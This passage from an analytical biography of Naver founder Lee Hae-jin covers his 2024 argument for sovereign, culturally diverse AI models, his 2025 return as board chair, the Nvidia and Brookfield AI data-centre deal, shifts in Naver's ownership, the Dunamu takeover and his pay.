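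Outside the company, Lee reportedly held a press event for LINE's stock market listing in 2016 and spoke to academic societies in 2019 about resisting global technology companies. This subject had come up in his 2017 testimony, and he returned to it before a much larger audience at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to The Korea Times' *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024), he spoke in the leaders' session, which South Korea's president and Britain's prime minister hosted.

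Lee began his argument, which Naver published the next day, by comparing search engines with AI models. A search engine shows many results and lets the user choose, whereas an AI model usually gives one answer straight away. Lee thought this loss of choice would affect children and teenagers most and treated it as a question of AI safety. He then quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that whoever controls the present controls the past. If a handful of AI models dominate, he said, people will know history and culture only through those models' answers, and this will shape the future. He argued that the world therefore needs many models that understand the culture of each region. He said Naver would help other countries develop "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country builds and runs under its own control, and would publish its own safety framework in June.

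Lee's argument has a gap, because the existence of many models does not give any one user more than one answer. A teenager who relies on a single national model could end up with a single national version of history, which is closer to what Orwell feared than to the remedy Lee proposed. The argument works better as a case against a few American companies supplying everyone, though Naver had an obvious commercial interest in that case because it was offering to provide the alternatives. It is still the fullest reasoning on record from Lee in these years, and he gave it at an event where he could choose his topic.

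### Delegation or avoidance

One explanation for Lee's silence is that he prefers to leave the talking to his chief executives, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Han dealt with the lawmakers in 2020 and the pay policy in 2021, which were her responsibilities and not Lee's as Global Investment Officer. Lee has continued to defer to his executives even since he became more visible in 2025. That June, three months after he returned as chair, he said, "I am not leading directly," according to Asia Economy.

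In 2020, opposition lawmakers thought Lee was avoiding accountability. Yoon Jae-ok, one of those who visited Naver's headquarters, said Lee had to appear because the issues called for someone to take a responsible position. Lee's attendance record gives their charge little support. He testified in each of the four years the Assembly is known to have summoned him, and in 2020 the politicians failed to agree on calling him.

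The charge is stronger when it concerns what he was willing to explain. In 2017 Lee was still a director and, in the commission's view, the person who controlled Naver. He apologised for the K League article but left it to Han to account for how Naver ran its news. In a 2021 e-mail to employees, he accepted the greatest responsibility for a failure of the company's culture. Delegation, though a reasonable way to run a large company, does not explain why the founder should take the blame in private and leave the public questions to someone else.

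## Return as board chair, March 2025 to December 2026

On 26 March 2025, Naver's shareholders elected Lee as an inside director, a board member who also works for the company. The directors met straight after the shareholders' meeting and made him chair. He gave up the post of Global Investment Officer. Choi Soo-yeon won another term as chief executive at the same meeting.

The board had approved his return in February. The Korea Times' *Naver founder Lee Hae-jin to return as board chair* (2025) connects the return with the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had trained strong AI models cheaply on less advanced chips. Some in the industry saw the return as a sign of trouble. An unnamed observer in The Korea Times' *Naver founder Lee returns as company board chief* (2025) said Korean technology firms had "fallen significantly behind in AI" and compared Lee with Larry Page, who became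 Google's chief executive again in 2011. The comparison is loose, because Page took over running Google, while Lee left Choi to run Naver.

When a shareholder asked how he would lead the board, Lee said his role was to support and cheer on the managers as they took on bold challenges, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Return of CEO Lee Hae-jin* (2025). Choi set out the product plan to build AI into search, advertising, shopping and content instead of selling it as a separate service. The Korea Times nevertheless expected Lee to oversee the company's overall strategy, and his part in the large deals of the next twenty months fits that expectation better than his own description of the role.

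### Sovereign AI and HyperCLOVA X

In 2023 Naver released HyperCLOVA X, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions) with a focus on Korean. It is Naver's candidate for a South Korean sovereign AI, meaning one built with the country's own infrastructure, data and workforce. By early 2025 Naver had invested nearly 1 trillion won in two data centres in South Korea.

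After the shareholders' meeting, Lee told reporters that it would be very unfortunate if the whole world relied on one or two search engines or AI platforms, and that the internet needed many services to stay diverse. He also rejected the idea that the age of search was ending. He cited Naver's survival for 25 years against companies like Google as grounds for confidence, The Korea Herald reported.

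This is a reason to want more AI suppliers, but not evidence that Naver can be one. The Korea Times reported on the same day that HyperCLOVA X, despite its strength in Korean, would struggle to compete directly with Google's and Meta's models. Naver's history is also a weaker guide than Lee suggested, because its search engine had the advantage of Knowledge iN, and a foreign model that writes good Korean takes away some of that advantage.

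Naver's leaders partly accepted the point. Choi said in February that the company was open to working with foreign technology companies and using outside language models. Lee told reporters in March that Naver should collaborate where it needed to, and named Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, as a possible partner.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose Naver Cloud as one of five teams that would compete to build a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build their own services. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud in January 2026, after the first evaluation. Naver Cloud's model used a ready-made component for processing images from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that this broke the requirement of independent development. Naver replied that the component was replaceable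 and that it had built the core of the model itself. The decision was awkward for Naver, which markets its AI as a way to avoid depending on foreign AI, but it concerned the origin of one component and leaves open how good the model was.

### The AI factory plan of June 2026

Naver's largest AI project of 2026 was a partnership with Nvidia. Madison Huang, a senior director at Nvidia and the daughter of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Naver in April to discuss AI for robots and other machines. Jensen Huang came to Seoul in June.

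On 5 June he and Lee had dinner with the heads of the SK and LG conglomerates at a barbecue restaurant near Hongik University, while reporters and a large crowd gathered. Lee paid the bill using a Naver Pay terminal that recognises customers' faces. ZDNet Korea's *이해진 네이버 "제가 쏠게요"* (2026) treats this as an advertisement for the terminal, which is plausible because Naver Pay was a latecomer to payments in shops and had hinted on Instagram that day that Lee would be paying.

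Three days later the two companies announced a joint plan for "AI factories", their name for large data centres that train and run AI models. According to ZDNet Korea's *이해진-젠슨 황, 웹툰 말풍선 우애* (2026), Naver would find the sites and build and run the centres, while Nvidia would supply the graphics processors (GPUs), look for customers around the world and share the revenue and business risk. Until then, Nvidia had mainly sold chips to Naver, and was paid for them whether or not Naver's data centres made a profit.

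Operators measure such centres by the electricity they can draw. According to Digital Today, Naver planned to start with 55 megawatts in the first half of 2027 and reach 200 megawatts in 2028 and eventually 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). A gigawatt is about four times the maximum capacity of Gak Sejong, Naver's biggest data centre, so the full plan needs other sites. The companies named the Asia-Pacific region, Europe and the Middle East as markets.

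At the event, Lee and Huang filled in the empty speech bubbles of a web comic in which a tired worker asks how to have both results and happiness. Lee wrote that happiness was pork belly and work was a perilla leaf, and that one should wrap them together and eat them in one bite.

### San Francisco and the 10 billion dollars

On 24 July 2026 Lee spoke at an AI summit in San Francisco that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, also attended. 정유림 (2026), in *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자*, reports that Lee Hae-jin announced that Nvidia and Brookfield, a global infrastructure investor, had decided to invest 10 billion dollars in Naver.

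Only a tenth of that money was for Naver itself. Nvidia agreed to buy 1 billion dollars of new Naver shares. Brookfield's part, up to 9 billion dollars, was for the data centre, and NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a nonbinding term sheet, an outline that neither side yet had to honour. Nvidia's purchase depended on 9 billion dollars of committed financing, so neither part of the sum Lee announced as settled was firm yet.

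For the first 200 megawatts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (2026), Brookfield sets up a separate company that owns the physical infrastructure, and Naver sets up a wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiary leases computing resources from Brookfield's company and sells computing power to outside customers.

This spares Naver an outlay it could hardly have made alone. At the exchange rate of early November, 9 billion dollars was about 12 trillion won, more than five times the company's operating profit for 2025. Choi told investors in August that the partnership minimized the initial burden on Naver's capital, and that Naver would sign up customers for the first capacity in advance. According to 정유림's report on the second quarter, *네이버, 2분기 매출 '역대 최대' 3조3888억원* (2026), Naver expects revenue from the project in the first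 half of 2027. The risk is in the lease, because the subsidiary will presumably still owe Brookfield's company rent if customers come slowly, though Nvidia has promised to carry part of the business risk.

CNA's *South Korea's Naver jumps 10% on Nvidia's US$1 billion investment plan* (2026) reported that Naver's shares rose by more than 10% on 27 July, the first day of trading after the summit. Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, visited Lee at Naver's offices in early September, and Brookfield said it would continue the partnership in later phases.

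Nvidia was originally due to pay Naver on 30 October. That day, Edaily's *엔비디아 내달 6일 네이버 3대 주주로* (2026) reported that Naver had met the 9-billion-dollar condition and that Nvidia would pay on 6 November. 정유림's *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입* (2026) confirms that Nvidia paid in full on 6 November, about 1.34 trillion won for 6,558,435 new shares.

### Independence with an American shareholder

Many people in South Korea could see a contradiction. Lee had argued for years against dependence on a few American companies, and he was now selling one of them a stake in Naver and building his largest project around its chips. The worry predated the deal. On the evening of the barbecue dinner, ZDNet Korea was carrying an article whose headline warned the Korean AI industry against becoming captive to Nvidia's ecosystem.

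Lee answered in San Francisco that Naver had found it hard to expand its knowledge and operating experience on a large scale by itself, and that the two partners would bring capital, global brands and networks. He said Naver dreamed of an internet that was not controlled and manipulated by one or two groups, and that many AIs had to be able to appear and operate for countries, groups and individuals. Naver would work towards this, he said, with companies around the world that shared the dream.

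Lee's mention of groups and individuals goes further than his 2024 speech in Seoul, but it doesn't answer the objection about Nvidia. Nvidia gains from a world with many AI models because each developer needs chips, so its interests and Lee's coincide on this point. But if all those models run on one company's hardware, their developers depend on a supplier that can raise prices, favour other customers or stop selling when its government tells it to.

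The AI factory also fits the usual definition of sovereign AI poorly. Naver will run the first 200 megawatts at Gak Sejong in South Korea, but Brookfield's company will own the physical infrastructure, and the processors come from Nvidia. Some of the customers will be foreign too, since NAVER (2026) offers the capacity to AI companies in both South Korea and the United States. Lee So-hyun (2026), in *NVIDIA Leads the Way in GPUs, Brookfield Invests $9 Billion*, describes a shift from buying GPUs to providing AI infrastructure worldwide, which is a different aim from a country supplying itself.

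Naver already depended on Nvidia's chips before 2026, and the agreement adds a more secure supply and a partner that loses money if the project fails. Naver has kept control of the operation and of its own models, so it can fairly claim more independence than if it rented everything from an American cloud company, though less than the word "sovereign" suggests.

### Who owns Naver

Nvidia's purchase made it Naver's third-largest shareholder, ahead of Lee. The published percentages vary because the number of shares changed twice in a few months and the exchange rate also moved.

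In July Naver expected to issue about 7.24 million shares at 204,500 won each, which would have given Nvidia a 4.54% stake. The investment was fixed at 1 billion dollars and the share price was fixed in won. 정유림 explains in *엔비디아, 네이버에 1조3412억원 투자 확정* (2026) that the won then rose, so the investment bought about 680,000 fewer shares and the stake came to 4.13%.

Naver also planned to cancel about 4.9 million of its own shares on 3 August to offset the new issue, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Nvidia takes 4.5% stake in Naver with $1 bil. strategic investment*. Cancelling shares raises every other shareholder's percentage, which probably explains why Lee Hae-jin's stake in August appears both as 3.91% and as 4.03%. A holding of about 6.1 million shares gives the lower figure before the cancellation and the higher one after it. But shares that a company holds in itself carry no votes,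 so the cancellation did not protect his voting power from the new issue.

The right-hand column below assumes that the other three holders kept the same number of shares.

| Shareholder | August 2026 | After Nvidia's payment |
|---|---|---|
| National Pension Service | 9.49% | about 9.1% |
| BlackRock | 7.09% | about 6.8% |
| Nvidia | none | 4.13% |
| Lee Hae-jin | 4.03% | about 3.9% |

정유림 gives Lee's new stake as about 3.8%, which is the same figure without rounding up.

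Lee owns less than 4% of Naver, so he cannot win a shareholder vote alone. He leads the company because other shareholders elected him to the board and the directors then chose him as chair, and both groups could withdraw their support. His position is fairly safe in practice because nobody else is in a position to take over. The two largest shareholders are a state pension fund and an asset manager, which invest other people's money and don't want to run a Korean internet company. Nvidia is a business partner in the plan Lee put forward. Lee also has authority within Naver because he founded it and chose or worked with many of its managers.

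Lee now chairs Naver's board, though he owns a smaller share of the company than he did in 2017, when Naver argued that he did not control it.

### The Dunamu deal

Lee also publicly backed a large acquisition in finance. On 27 November 2025 he spoke at a press conference where Naver announced that its payments subsidiary, Naver Financial, would take over Dunamu, the operator of Upbit, South Korea's leading cryptocurrency exchange. Under the planned share swap, Dunamu's shareholders would receive about 2.54 new Naver Financial shares for each Dunamu share, and Dunamu would become a wholly owned subsidiary of Naver Financial.

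The swap reduces Naver's share of Naver Financial because Dunamu's owners become shareholders there. When asked about shrinking stakes at the press conference, Lee said that business came first and shareholding second. Eight months later, he acted on the same principle by accepting a smaller share of Naver itself to bring in Nvidia.

A year after it was announced, the deal was still waiting for a decision from the Fair Trade Commission. The commission opened its formal review on 10 November 2026 and warned that the takeover could substantially restrict competition in online payments and cryptocurrency exchanges. It was also examining a market that did not yet exist, for won stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value equal to the won's. Jun Sung-bok, the official in charge of merger reviews, could not recall the commission ever assessing a market before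 it formed. He justified this by citing draft legislation and the companies' documents, which showed a strong interest in entering the market, as Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Antitrust review of Naver's Dunamu takeover to conclude by year-end*.

Approval looked more likely than refusal. Naver Financial and Dunamu had offered remedies, which reportedly include equal treatment for competitors, and the commission's examiner thought these would be enough. The examiner's favourable view is significant because the role resembles a prosecutor's, but the commissioners make the decision and can add their own conditions. They intended to finish by the end of the year.

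The companies have repeatedly moved their timetable. In July 2026 they postponed the shareholder votes from August to 19 November and completion of the swap from September to 31 December, according to 정유림's *네이버파이낸셜·두나무 주식교환 또 3개월 순연* (2026). Newsway's *공정위, 네이버파이낸셜·두나무 결합 심의 착수* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the latest date for the votes. The final hearing was still to come on 18 November, as Newspim's *네이버·두나무 기업결합 최종 시험대* (2026) reported, and even a quick approval would leave the takeover incomplete at the end of 2026.

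### Pay

Naver paid Lee 1.598 billion won for the first half of 2026: 770 million in salary, a bonus of 760 million and 68 million in other income. The board justified the bonus by Naver's 2025 results, with sales of 12 trillion won and an operating profit of 2.2 trillion, and by Lee's work as founder and chair in improving the company's governance and setting its long-term direction. 정유림 (2026), in *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원*, puts chief executive Choi Soo-yeon's pay for the same period at 2.667 billion won.

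Lee's salary was higher than Choi's 550 million won, but her bonus was almost twice his. This matches the division of work the two have described, in which she is responsible for the year's results. Lee earned only slightly more than the company's chief operating officer and about 17 times as much as the average employee. His pay is small compared with his shares, which were worth about 1.25 trillion won at the price Nvidia paid. A 1% rise in the share price would increase their value by roughly eight times his pay for the half-year.

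### A more public chair

Lee made his first official appearance of 2025 five days before his election, at a forum on digital medicine at Seoul National University Hospital, where Naver was funding research with a 30 billion won donation. He said Naver had to ride the wave of AI boldly and should invest in clever people first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hae-jin, Returning to Naver, Makes Public Appearance* (2025). He took questions from reporters the following week and again in November, at the Dunamu announcement.

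In 2026 he became much more visible, especially between June and September. In July, during Lee's trip to Toronto and Silicon Valley, 정단비 (2026) wrote in *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'* that AI had woken the "reclusive manager". She attributed the change to his judgement that Naver had little time to gain ground in AI. This is a reasonable guess, and the deals he was making give a further reason. Nvidia and Brookfield were committing money for years ahead, and a founder who chairs the board can speak for the company's long-term plans in a way that a chief executive on a fixed term cannot.

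Lee had something to announce or promote on most of these occasions. In the coverage of his remarks in March 2025 and in June and July 2026, he talks about competition, diversity and investment. The coverage includes no statement from him on AI safety, which he had raised in Seoul in 2024, or on how governments should regulate AI. He came closest in San Francisco, when he warned about one or two groups controlling AI, but he proposed more competitors as the remedy and didn't mention rules.
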